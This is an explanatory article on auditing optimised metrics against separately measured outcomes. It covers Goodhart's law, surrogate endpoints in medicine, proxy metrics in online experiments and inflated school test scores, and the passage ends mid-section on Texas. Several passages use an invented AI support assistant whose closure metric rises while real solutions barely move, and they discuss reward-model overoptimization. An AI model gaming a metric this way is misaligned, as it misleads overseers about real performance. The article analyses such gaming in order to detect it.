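# Checking an optimised metric against a separately measured outcome

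## What an outcome audit compares

An outcome audit repeatedly compares a number that an organisation is trying to raise with a separate measurement of the result the number stands for. Organisations use such numbers because the results they care about are often slow, expensive or awkward to observe. For example, a school system that wants educated children might tie pay to test scores, and a software company that wants to solve its customers' problems might count closed tickets. The number and the result usually move together at first, which is why the organisation chose the number. The audit checks whether they still move together after people, or a training procedure, have spent months pushing the number up.

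The target metric is the number that a company trains a model to raise or uses to set a team's pay, or that a regulator uses to judge a firm. The outcome is the real-world result that the target metric represents. Few outcomes can be inspected directly, so an auditor needs an audit measure, which is a separate measurement of the outcome that nobody is rewarded for improving. If managers also had to hit this second number, it would be another target metric, however carefully it was designed. Optimisation pressure is how hard people or training procedures push the target metric up, whether through a bonus, thousands of rounds of automated training, or picking the best-scoring of forty versions.

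Two quantities summarise the comparison. The gap is the difference between the target metric and the audit measure on a common scale, and it widens when the metric improves more than the audit measure. The confirmed share is the change in the audit measure divided by the change in the target metric over the same period. If both rise by 5 points, the confirmed share is one. If the metric rises, the share is zero when the audit measure doesn't change and negative when it falls. Both quantities need a starting point, so the first round of the audit measure, the baseline wave, has to come before optimisation begins or as close to it as possible.

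### An invented example

A hypothetical company uses an AI assistant to answer support requests. The company tunes the assistant to raise the percentage of tickets that close and stay closed for 48 hours, which it can get from the ticket log at no extra cost. It also pays interviewers to call randomly chosen customers 14 days after their request and ask whether the problem is solved.

| | Before tuning | After six months | Change |
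|---|---|---|---|
| Target metric: tickets closed and not reopened within 48 hours | 78% | 86% | +8 points |
| Audit measure: problems really solved, from interviews after 14 days | 70% | 71% | +1 point |
| Gap | 8 points | 15 points | +7 points |

The ticket log shows an eight-point gain for the assistant over the half-year. Customer interviews confirm one of those points, or one eighth of the gain. Even that point carries sampling error, because interviewers reach only a sample of customers, but we treat the figures as exact for now. The other seven points could reflect customers who gave up, who telephoned instead, or whose problem came back on the fifth day.

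### Goodhart's and Campbell's observations

The worry behind the comparison is older than machine learning. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, stated it in a paper for a July 1975 conference in Sydney. The Reserve Bank of Australia lists that paper as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. As Goodhart (2006) repeats it, the law is that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

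The regularity Goodhart had in mind was the relationship between the amount of money that people and firms hold and their incomes and interest rates. His 1970 estimates suggested that this relationship was fairly stable both for narrow money, M1, and for a broader measure, £M3, which includes interest-bearing deposits. The Bank preferred £M3 as its main measure, and used the apparent stability as one argument for dropping direct controls on credit. In 1972 and 1973, after the controls were dropped, £M3 grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, while M1 remained consistent with the earlier relationship. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that such relationships became unreliable in most developed countries at the time, and that the breakdown was almost always worst for the measure that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

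The contrast between £M3 and M1 resembles an outcome audit in that policy relied much more on £M3 than on M1, but it is only suggestive evidence. Goodhart calls the original remark a "jocular footnote", and critics at the time blamed the breakdown on lax monetary policy. He attributes it to banks that, once free to compete, offered such attractive deposit rates that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out loans and depositing the money straight back. If he is right, the reform that relied on the regularity was a major cause of its breakdown.

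Goodhart's law is best known in a shorter form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this wording and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with popularising it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the scrutiny of British universities. The shorter form leaves out that Goodhart wrote about a relationship between two quantities, which can only be monitored by measuring both.

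Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied the evaluation of social programmes, was more concerned with what people do to an indicator once decisions depend on it. According to his law, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote in full in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, the more weight a quantitative indicator carries in social decisions, the harder people will try to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to damage the activity it is meant to track. In one of Campbell's cases, from Texarkana, outside contractors who were paid for pupils' gains in test scores taught the answers to items on the final test. The scores became a worse guide to what the children knew, and the teaching suffered. An outcome audit detects damage to the indicator fairly directly, but detects damage to the underlying process only as far as it affects the audit measure. In the invented company,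 for instance, a support team that stopped reporting product faults to the engineers might do harm that no customer noticed within 14 days.

### Four ways a metric and its outcome part company

Neither law explains how the collapse happens. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms and describe them using a simple model. A decision-maker has a true goal, G, but can act only on a metric, M, so it keeps only the states of the world where M exceeds some threshold. Raising the threshold increases the optimisation pressure.

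The regressional variant of Goodhart's law can occur without bad faith or a mistake. Suppose the metric M equals the goal G plus some noise. Selecting for a high M then selects partly for a high G and partly for a lot of noise, so at the top of the range the goal falls short of the metric on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. If G and the noise are independent and normally distributed, with variances a and b, and everything is measured from its average, then the expected value of the goal among cases that score m on the metric is a/(a + b) times m.

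Suppose the company chose the support assistant from many versions. In the formula, the noise is then whatever makes a version better or worse at closing tickets than at solving problems. If the versions' real differences in solving problems had three times the variance of that noise, the company should expect about three quarters of the metric's gain to be real. For noise alone to reduce the confirmed share to one eighth, it would need seven times the variance of the real differences.

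Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional variant the most fundamental because it affects every inexact metric. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of the classification, denies that it is Goodhart's law at all. The objection has some merit, because the relationship between metric and goal has not changed. A decision-maker who knows both variances can also discount the metric in advance, which is why *Embedded Agency* treats this variant as the easiest to beat. Whether or not it counts as Goodhart's law, it makes a confirmed share somewhat below one normal, so such a share does not prove misconduct.

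The extremal variant is harder to foresee. Optimisation pushes the system into a range where the old relationship between metric and outcome no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in gales beyond its design limit, so its readings no longer predict damage as they did at lower speeds. The tickets that stayed closed before tuning may have been mostly easy ones, such as password resets. To get from 78% to 86%, the assistant has to close harder ones, and 48 hours of silence may mean something quite different for a hard ticket than for an easy one.

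In the causal variant, the decision-maker's own intervention breaks the link. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, and builds so many that they change the wind. This can happen even if the decision-maker understood the original relationship perfectly. One form they describe, an intervention on an intermediate step, closely fits the support assistant. A solved problem leads a customer to stop writing, and the customer's silence keeps the ticket closed. If the company hides the button that reopens a ticket, more customers stay silent and the metric rises, but just as many problems remain unsolved.

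Language models offer a related case, in which a third factor drives both the metric's cue and the goal. Developers train a reward model on human judgements, then train another model to raise the score it gives. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) supposes that informative answers tend to be both long and good, and that the reward model has come to use length as a cue. Training against this reward model would then yield longer answers that are no better. The paper reports no measurement of this effect.

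The adversarial variant involves other agents with their own goals. In the standard story, British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Manheim and Garrabrant repeat this story but express some doubt about its historical accuracy. Similarly, a contractor who earns a fee for each ticket that stays closed could ask dissatisfied customers to open a new ticket instead of reopening the old one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not study this variant, reasoning that its 2022 models were not powerful enough for such strategies, and warned that its results might not hold for models that were.

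The variants often occur together, and they can all look the same in an audit because each can make the metric rise by more than the audit measure. Finding out which one is responsible takes further investigation, such as reading the transcripts.

How much harm discrepancies between metric and goal do depends a good deal on how they are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect when the discrepancies follow a normal distribution. When they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge discrepancies are more common than huge successes. Metric and goal then correlate negatively among the top values of the metric, so selecting harder makes things worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi add what they call the benign case, in which the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed. The correlation shrinks towards zero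 among the highest scorers, but the goal keeps rising.

Given that last result, an auditor who looked only at whether the two measures correlate among the best-scoring versions of the assistant might reject the metric while customers were still benefiting from it. The confirmed share avoids this error because it tracks the change in the measured outcome. The theorems describe what happens in the limit, under assumed distributions, so a company that has never measured its own discrepancies cannot know which of these results applies to it.

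### Why the widening says more than the level

The company can conclude little from an 8-point gap in the baseline wave, because the two figures count different things. Some customers give up without reopening a ticket, some problems return after the 48 hours are over, and some people tell an interviewer that a problem persists when it has only left them annoyed. All of this was true before anyone tuned the assistant. The company could not take much comfort from a gap of zero either, since the two measures could both overstate the assistant's performance by the same amount.

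Let the target metric equal the true outcome plus an error d, and let the audit measure equal the true outcome plus an error e. The gap between them is d − e, so its level combines two errors that nobody can separate. The change in the gap is the change in d minus the change in e. If the interviewers keep their questions, sampling and 14-day delay the same, e should stay roughly constant, and the 7-point widening is then the metric's drift away from the outcome.

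The argument depends heavily on that "if". If the company hired more sceptical interviewers halfway through, the audit measure would fall and the gap would widen with no change in the assistant. A difference in scale can also widen the gap. If closures have always risen by two points for every extra point of problems solved, a genuine improvement widens the gap, and the confirmed share is one half. The confirmed share also becomes erratic when the metric has hardly moved, because it is then divided by a number close to zero. It is best read alongside the widening in points.

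Levels still matter for other purposes. After six months, 29% of problems remain unsolved according to the interviews, and a manager deciding whether to hire more human staff needs that number more than any change in the gap.

### Checks that answer other questions

Companies already run checks on their metrics that can easily be mistaken for an outcome audit. The most common is to verify the calculation. An analyst goes back to the ticket log, counts the tickets that closed, removes those that customers reopened within 48 hours, and sees whether the result is 86%. This catches duplicate records, time-zone errors and omitted tickets. In the invented company, the analyst would get exactly 86% and the metric would pass, because its problem was not in the arithmetic.

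Another common check compares incoming data with earlier data. Engineers might watch the topics, languages and lengths of customers' messages for signs that the assistant now faces requests unlike those they tested it on. This check is worth doing and can help explain a gap, since a new product that brings in unfamiliar faults may well affect closures and real solutions differently. But optimisation changes the assistant's replies, and it can do so while customers keep asking the same questions in the same proportions. Monitoring inputs would then raise no alarm during the six months in which the gap grew from 8 points to 15. The mix of requests can also shift sharply while the metric and the outcome keep moving together.

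People disagree about whether organisations need outcome audits. Some think careful validation before launch is enough, while others think only continued checking against a separate measure will do. Still others would build checks into the metric itself, or weaken the incentives so that nobody optimises the metric hard enough to stop it tracking the outcome. These views differ on five questions: whether a validated metric stays valid once someone optimises it, what counts as an independent measure, how wide a gap should trigger action, who must measure and who must act, and when an audit is worth its cost.

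## First view: validate the metric before launch

People who hold the first view would put most of the effort into choosing the metric. They would test it against the outcome before anyone's pay or any training run depends on it, and then rely on it. Medicine and online experimentation have done this the longest. Both fields use the term "surrogate" for a quick measure that stands in for a slow outcome, and online companies also use "proxy".

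The main argument for this view is that waiting for the final outcome takes too long. A company that changes how it ranks posts may want to know how many people will still use the service in six months, but its test may last only a week. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the knowledge of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, typically lasting between three days and three months. If a company waited half a year for each result, its product would usually have changed by the time the result arrived. In medicine, a trial that counts deaths has to continue until enough patients have died, and patients outside it may die in the meantime without a drug that might have helped them.

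A less obvious argument is that a good surrogate can be more informative than the outcome. Whether someone has a job nine years after a training course depends on many things besides the course, and these add noise. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) prove that if short-term measures capture the whole effect of a programme, and past data have established how those measures predict the outcome, then the predictions give a more precise estimate of that effect than the outcome does. An organisation that insisted on measuring the outcome would then wait longer for a less precise estimate, though both conditions are difficult to meet.

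### A success and a failure

HIV treatment is the standard example of this approach succeeding. People with untreated HIV usually take years to develop AIDS, so early trials that counted AIDS cases and deaths were slow. Viral load, the amount of the virus's genetic material in a blood sample, falls within weeks when a drug works. From the late 1990s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a lasting fall in viral load as grounds for full approval. There was good biological reason to trust this measure, because the virus destroys the immune cells whose loss causes AIDS, and a drug that stops the virus multiplying therefore acts near the start of the disease process.

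Doctors treating heart-attack survivors had a surrogate that seemed about as plausible. Survivors with frequent extra beats from the heart's lower chambers were more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs also prevented deaths. By the end of March 1989 it had recruited 2,309 patients. Investigators randomly assigned a drug or a placebo only to the 1,727 whose extra beats one of the drugs had already suppressed. Everyone given a drug in the main comparison had therefore already improved on the surrogate.

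NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports the final count for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), or nearly five extra deaths for every hundred patients treated. Both drugs would have passed a check of whether they suppressed extra beats.

People often cite CAST as evidence against surrogates, but supporters of the first view can fairly cite it too. Doctors had adopted the surrogate because it predicted death among untreated patients. Nobody had shown that improving it with a drug would save lives. A trial like CAST, run before the drugs came into wide use, would have been the validation this view recommends.

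### How the surrogate can improve while the outcome worsens

Statisticians call this result the surrogate paradox. It arises most simply when a treatment affects the outcome in more than one way. In a linear model, the total effect on the outcome is the effect that passes through the surrogate plus the effect that bypasses it. If suppressing extra beats had saved one life per hundred patients in CAST, the drugs would have had to cause about six deaths per hundred in some other way. The trial's final report found excess deaths both from abnormal rhythms and from shock after a further heart attack, but could not explain the mechanism.

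A hidden common cause can also make a surrogate look better than it is. A badly damaged heart may cause both extra beats and a higher risk of death, in which case removing the beats doesn't repair the damage. Online, people with plenty of free time click more this week and are also more likely to still be using the site next year. A change that increases clicks doesn't give them more free time, so it may not improve retention.

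The paradox can arise even when the whole effect passes through the surrogate. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that when short-term engagement and long-term retention have hidden common causes, engagement may rise overall while retention falls. For instance, average clicks could rise while more people leave if a change draws many extra clicks from devoted users, who would have stayed anyway, but loses a few from wavering users, for whom those clicks were a reason to stay.

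### Prentice's criterion

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test in 1989. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, quote his definition of a valid surrogate: a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. To apply the definition, Prentice required that the surrogate predict the outcome, and that once an analyst knows a patient's surrogate value, learning which treatment the patient received adds nothing to the prediction. He also required that any effect on the surrogate change the average risk of the outcome.

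In the invented support company, closed tickets are the surrogate and solved problems are the outcome. Suppose for simplicity that every solved problem belongs to a ticket that stayed closed. Before tuning, 70 of every 78 closed tickets were solved, or 90%. After tuning, 71 of every 86 were solved, or 83%. Closed tickets therefore fail the criterion, because knowing which version of the assistant handled a closed ticket still helps predict whether the problem was solved.

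The criterion is hard to satisfy. Checking it requires data on both the surrogate and the outcome, so somebody has to wait for the outcome at least once. The analyst must also show that no effect remains, and a small trial may fail to detect a remaining effect. The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls the criteria conceptually important but "of limited usefulness in practice".

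### Validation across many trials

A more practical approach is to check, across many finished trials, whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. For each trial, the analyst estimates the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome, and plots the pair as one point on a graph. The analyst then fits a line through the points. The trial-level R², which runs from zero to one, is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the line explains. In a new trial that has measured only the surrogate, the analyst can use the line to predict the effect on the outcome.

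Analysts also calculate a patient-level R², which measures how closely the surrogate and the outcome are correlated among individual patients. It can be high even when the surrogate is useless for judging treatments. For example, extra heartbeats after a heart attack did predict which patients would die. Guidance from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which Weir and Taylor quote, therefore warns against relying only on patient-level association, particularly from a single trial.

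The minimum acceptable trial-level R² is partly a matter of judgement. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care has set cut-offs, though Weir and Taylor think context must matter as well. Another option is to calculate the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in the surrogate that would justify concluding that the outcome improves too. This helps decision-makers because a weaker surrogate automatically needs a larger improvement to support that conclusion.

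The method depends on past trials that ran long enough to measure the outcome. It also relies on the relationship between the surrogate and the outcome in those trials holding for new treatments. If twenty drugs lower a surrogate by one mechanism and the twenty-first lowers it by another, the results from the first twenty may be of little use in predicting the new drug's effect on the outcome.

### The surrogate index

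Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang developed a method for cases with few long trials but plenty of ordinary records. Suppose an education authority wants to know whether smaller classes raise the high-school graduation rate, but so far has only maths and reading scores from its experiment. It starts with records of earlier pupils, which contain both their scores and whether they graduated, and works out how the scores predict graduation. It then applies this prediction to each pupil in the experiment. The prediction is the surrogate index:

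μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The index for a pupil with scores s and background x is the average outcome Y among earlier pupils with the same scores and background. The estimated effect of small classes is the average index in small classes minus the average index in ordinary ones.

This estimate is right only under three assumptions. The experiment has to compare like with like, which random assignment ensures. The scores have to satisfy Prentice's criterion, which means small classes can't help pupils graduate in ways the tests miss, such as by improving their behaviour. And the relationship between scores and graduation has to be the same in the old records as in the experiment. Athey and colleagues call this last assumption comparability, and say earlier work relied on it without stating it.

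Their advertising example shows how comparability can fail. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were often interested in the product, so clicks predicted purchases. A clickbait advertisement also attracts clicks from people with no interest in buying, so the old relationship overstates its sales. Adding time spent on the seller's website as a second surrogate would reduce the error, because people tricked into clicking tend to leave quickly. Predictions based on several surrogates are generally harder to distort than those based on one.

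Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a Californian job-training programme of the 1980s. In Riverside, researchers followed 4,405 welfare recipients in the programme and 1,040 in the control group for nine years. Athey and colleagues built the index from the records of 13,725 people at three other sites. They hid Riverside's long-term results and used the index to predict them from the site's early data on employment, earnings and welfare. The table compares the index with a naive estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will last.

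| Quarters of data used | Naive estimate of the employment gain | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| Measured over all 36 quarters | 6.4 points | 6.4 points |

With a year and a half of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the result measured over nine years, while the naive estimate was nearly double that result. Riverside pushed people to take any job quickly, and its large early gains faded.

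Someone with only the early data would have less reason to trust this success. After one quarter the index was badly wrong, but its standard error of only 0.3 points would have made it look precise. Athey and colleagues show that their assumptions together have no testable implications in the data the method normally uses. They could test them here because they had the full nine years of data. By six quarters they could no longer detect any effect that bypassed the surrogates, but the comparability assumption still failed its test, even though the final estimate was close. Without the Prentice assumption, six quarters of data are compatible with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4.

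As a remedy, they propose a public library that records which surrogates have matched long-term results in which kinds of programme. A future job-training scheme could then reuse an index that had worked several times before. This seems sensible for similar programmes, though GAIN is only one entry.

The index has also done well in business. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared index-based estimates with customers' actual revenue over 18 months and found the two indistinguishable after the first month. It also found that a targeting rule that maximised only the first one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat existing practice. Other evidence is less favourable. Sigerson and colleagues describe a 21-month experiment at Pandora, a music-streaming service, on how many advertisements listeners would tolerate. Methods that estimated the long-term effect from non-experimental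 records were often biased, and some got the direction wrong.

### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

Large online companies can avoid some of these assumptions because they have run so many randomised experiments, which they call A/B tests. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, use a company's past tests to choose a proxy for the next one. They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect in a test and the true long-term effect:

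quality = r / √(1 + noise/signal)

Here r is the correlation between true effects on the proxy and true effects on the outcome. Noise is the variance that chance adds to the proxy's measured effect within one test, and signal is the variance of the proxy's true effects across tests.

Under this formula, the best proxy depends on the size of the test. Suppose one proxy has r = 0.8 and three times as much noise as signal, and another has r = 0.5 and a quarter as much noise as signal. Their qualities are 0.40 and 0.45, so the less aligned proxy is better. In a test with ten times as many users, the noise falls to a tenth and the qualities become 0.70 and 0.49, so the more aligned proxy is better. A company that validates a single proxy and uses it for tests of every size will therefore often use the wrong one.

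Chance differences between test groups can distort estimates of r. If a test happens to put keener users in the treatment group, the proxy and the outcome will both look better there, so they will seem to agree. Sigerson and colleagues note that analysts can find strong relationships like this even after reshuffling users at random, which removes any treatment effect. Tripuraneni and colleagues use a statistical model to separate this shared noise from the true effects, then choose the weighted mix of proxies with the highest quality.

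They tried the method on 307 tests from a recommendation system, scoring it only on tests they had not used to fit it. The mix reached a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.28 for an earlier method and 0.26 for the best single proxy. These numbers are modest. If effects are normally distributed around zero, as the paper assumes when it relates quality to errors of direction, a correlation of 0.30 means that the proxy and the true long-term effect have the same sign in about 60% of tests, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement should be better for clear results, which are the ones companies mainly act on, but the 60% figure gives some idea of how much uncertainty can remain after careful validation.

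The method also assumes that the next test comes from the same population as the previous ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues call this assumption strong and unsuitable for some applications, although they found no significant evidence against it in their own data.

### PROXIMA and the check on user segments

An average can hide groups of users for whom the proxy is misleading. More viewing time might mean satisfaction among new users and lead to fatigue among heavy ones. Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, proposes a score that takes this into account:

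R = 0.6 C + 0.2 DA + 0.2 (1 − FR)

C is the correlation between short-term and long-term effects across experiments, rescaled to run from zero to one. Directional accuracy (DA) is the share of experiments in which the two effects have the same sign. The fragility rate (FR) is the share of user segments in which the proxy's effect has the opposite sign to the overall long-term effect.

Amudala reports a score of 0.80 and a fragility rate of 13% on advertising data, and a score of 0.62 and a fragility rate of 68% on data from a short-video service. Launch decisions based on the best proxy agreed with the long-term outcome in all 50 advertising experiments and in 29 of the 30 video experiments.

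The high agreement is weak evidence for the score. The experiments were simulated, and the 50 advertising ones were random slices of a single trial, all with the same treatment. The long-term outcome favoured launch in all 50 of them and in 29 of the 30 video ones, so approving every launch would have done equally well. Ranking the proxies by plain correlation also put the same one first.

The segment check is also flawed because it compares the proxy within a segment to the long-term effect on all users. If a change harms heavy users but has a positive effect overall, the proxy can correctly fall among heavy users, and PROXIMA will still mark that segment as one where the proxy fails. Amudala chose this comparison because launch decisions affect all users, but a company that wants to know where its proxy is wrong should compare it with the long-term effect in the same segment. Checking segments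 is still a good idea, but it needs to be tested on real experiments.

### How often validated proxies hold up

Most of the experts whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted were not very worried about proxies that move in the opposite direction from the long-term outcome. A Netflix review of 200 A/B tests found that the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of them. Microsoft researchers found no experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. The experts also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the short-term version of the same metric.

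Most changes to a mature product make little difference, and two measures that both show no effect count as agreeing, which can raise the Netflix figure. According to Amudala's account of the same study, the surrogate's precision for launch decisions was 79%, so the longer measurement would not have supported about one in five of the launches the surrogate recommended. That error rate may be acceptable in a film service that wants faster decisions, but terrible in a cardiac ward.

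Known reversals tend to involve content quality, aggressive charging or prices. Facebook, for example, kept a random group of users on a version of its feed with fewer penalties for low-quality posts, including clickbait. After a month those users were more active by most measures, and post views were up about 0.4%, but after two years they were less active. Sigerson and colleagues add that systematic public evidence is scarce, and that companies usually stop tests with very large effects early. The long experiments that gave the experts their confidence are therefore not a fair sample.

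Validation also applies only to the kind of change the company tested. One expert gave the example of a company that finds that engagement on day 7 correlates with engagement on day 60, then starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. The notifications raise engagement on day 7, but they played no part in the original correlation.

### Spotify's warning about building for the proxy

Mårten Schultzberg, a data scientist at Spotify, describes the same problem from the product team's side. In the main example of *When Proxy Metrics Break*, a listener who "likes" a song probably means to come back to it, so likes are a reasonable early sign of retention. A team can raise likes by recommending better music, but it can also raise them by enlarging or animating the button, which doesn't improve the music. Schultzberg says he has seen teams raise a proxy by 20% in experiments and later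 find that the long-term metric barely moved. He gives no other figures, so the claim rests on his experience.

He accepts that optimising the proxy directly would work if the proxy caused the long-term outcome, but objects that a company can rarely establish this or rule out that the effect stops at some point. Someone who already has hundreds of liked songs may gain nothing from another, and a library full of songs liked by accident could even drive people away. He adds that teams win praise for improving the proxy this quarter, and may be working on something else by the time the retention figures are available.

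Schultzberg would keep proxies but stop designing features around them. He recommends using several proxies that differ from each other and checking major changes against the long-term goal. Spotify often runs this check by leaving 10% of users on the old version for some weeks. Schultzberg depends on proxies for speed, so his support for continued checking is a significant concession. Amudala makes a similar concession, advising companies to monitor proxies over time and periodically measure long-term outcomes.

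### Medicine's compromise: approve first, confirm later

Drug regulation makes the same concession. In 1992, when AIDS patients were pressing for faster access to treatment, the FDA created accelerated approval. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious illness on evidence that the drug improves a surrogate reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must also run a confirmatory trial that measures the benefit itself, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails.

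This bargain gives the company little reason to hurry its confirmatory trial, because the drug is already on sale and the trial can cost the company that revenue. For example, the FDA approved Makena, an injection against premature birth, in 2011 because it reduced births before 37 weeks. The confirmatory trial, published in 2019, found neither fewer premature births nor healthier babies, but the FDA did not withdraw its approval until April 2023.

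Congress tightened the rules in December 2022. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, companies must report progress every six months, and the agency can withdraw drugs through a faster procedure. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on when a trial counts as under way. These changes address delays in confirmatory trials, but the first approval decision still rests on surrogates. Weir and Taylor would go further in the same direction, with more conditional approvals, and would apply the approach to decisions about who pays for a drug as well as whether it can be sold.

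A single confirmatory trial can settle many questions about a drug because patients later take the same pill that was tested. But developers keep changing a support assistant or ranking system after launch, often in whatever direction raises the metric, so a comparison made at launch covers only the version they launched.

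## Second view: keep checking against a separate measure

People who hold the second view think that validating a metric before launch is useful, but that the results don't hold for long. Once teachers, staff or developers start trying to raise the number, they change the behaviour that made it a good guide, and data from before the change can't show what the new behaviour does. The only way to tell whether a later gain is real is to check the outcome again, using a measure that nobody has a reason to raise.

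School testing has the longest record of such comparisons. Most of it comes from the United States, where states and districts increasingly judged schools by test scores during the 1980s. The studies compare results on a high-stakes test, which have consequences for pupils, teachers or schools, with results on an audit test, which covers the same subject but has few or no consequences. Like all these studies, *Nonparametric Comparisons of High-Stakes and Low-Stakes Trends* (Thiessen, Magda and Ho, 2008) is based on the idea that pupils who have really become better readers should also do better on other reading tests.

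Lorrie Shepard, an education researcher, finds independent confirmation of what pupils know more compelling than teachers' accounts of how the tests have changed their lessons. In *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, she points out that policymakers who think teachers are resisting accountability will discount those accounts.

### The district that changed its test

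In 1987 John Cannell, a physician in West Virginia, wondered why his state's pupils kept scoring above the national average when they did poorly on other measures. He surveyed the other states and found that elementary pupils in every one of them were above average. A real improvement across the country could have produced this result, because test publishers calculate the national average from an earlier sample of pupils. To find out whether the improvement was real or the scores were false, somebody had to give pupils a different test.

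Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, did this in a large, poor urban district that agreed to take part only if it stayed anonymous. Until 1986 the district used one commercial multiple-choice test. It then switched to a similar one, published every school's median score, and put schools under pressure to do well. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 third-graders in 36 schools.

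The scores are in grade equivalents, where 3.7 is the national median for the spring of third grade and each tenth is a month of school. In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 on the old test in 1986 and only 3.7 on the new one in 1987. By 1990 the median on the new test had risen to about 4.3. When the researchers gave the old test again, the median school scored 3.83, four months below the 1986 result. After they adjusted for the age of the old test's national norms, the figure was 3.7, about six months below the score on the new test.

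The four-month fall doesn't necessarily mean pupils knew less mathematics than in 1986. Schools were preparing for the old test then, so the 1986 score was probably inflated too, and some of the fall may reflect lost practice with that test. The study therefore lacks a clean baseline wave, so nobody can calculate a confirmed share from it. It does show that the district's good results depended heavily on which test pupils took.

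The researchers also compared the scores of individual pupils who took the district's test and one other test in 1990. Their results for mathematics were:

| Second test | Pupils | How far pupils fell below their score on the district's test |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel form of the district's test, with different questions | 136 | 0 percentile points |
| The district's former test | about 750 | 16 percentile points |
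| A new test of the same content in other formats | 707 | 15 percentile points |

The parallel form is the most useful part of the design because it helps check whether low effort explains the lower scores. Pupils had no reason to try hard on any of the researchers' tests, but low effort should have lowered scores on the parallel form too, and it didn't. The new test used some harder kinds of question, so the researchers first gave it in two other districts to work out how its scores corresponded to those on the district's test.

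The reading results were less consistent. Scores on the old test fell by four months between 1986 and 1990, but in 1990 the median school did about as well on the old test as on the current one. This is unsurprising, because the district's own reading score had risen by only one month since 1987, so there was little gain to check. Changes in the schools' ethnic mix couldn't explain the overall decline, because the mix barely changed on average.

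The evidence comes from a few dozen schools in one district. Another district withdrew weeks before testing because it feared the political consequences of being identified, so districts that allow such studies may not be typical.

### Kentucky and Texas

A state can't bring back an old test as easily, but it can compare its own test results with those of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal programme that tests samples of pupils. Trained administrators run NAEP instead of class teachers, each pupil answers only some of the questions, and no school or pupil receives a score. A teacher therefore gains nothing by preparing a class for it.

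Kentucky introduced a demanding state test, KIRIS, in 1992 and used the results to reward and sanction schools. *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (RAND, 1998), by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron, examines whether the large gains that followed were real. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores on KIRIS rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation, while Kentucky's NAEP reading score fell slightly. In mathematics, Kentucky's scores rose on both tests, but the KIRIS gains were roughly four times as large. Kentucky had designed KIRIS to measure skills similar to those in NAEP, so a difference in content is less likely to explain the discrepancy.

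Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) found in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* that Kentucky's teachers also attributed the early gains far more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

Kentucky also shows that an audit measure can drift. The state's NAEP reading average rose from 211.6 to 217.5 by 1998, a statistically significant gain. Lauress Wise, who analysed the 1998 results, noted that the share of the sample left out of the average had grown from 3.9% to 8.9%. The excluded pupils had disabilities or limited English, and leaving out more of them would tend to raise the average even if nobody read better.

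The gains in Texas were so large that people called them the "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the state test, TAAS, to graduate, and the state used the scores in judging teachers and principals. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared TAAS with NAEP. To put the two tests on a common scale, they divided each change in the average score by the standard deviation of the scores.

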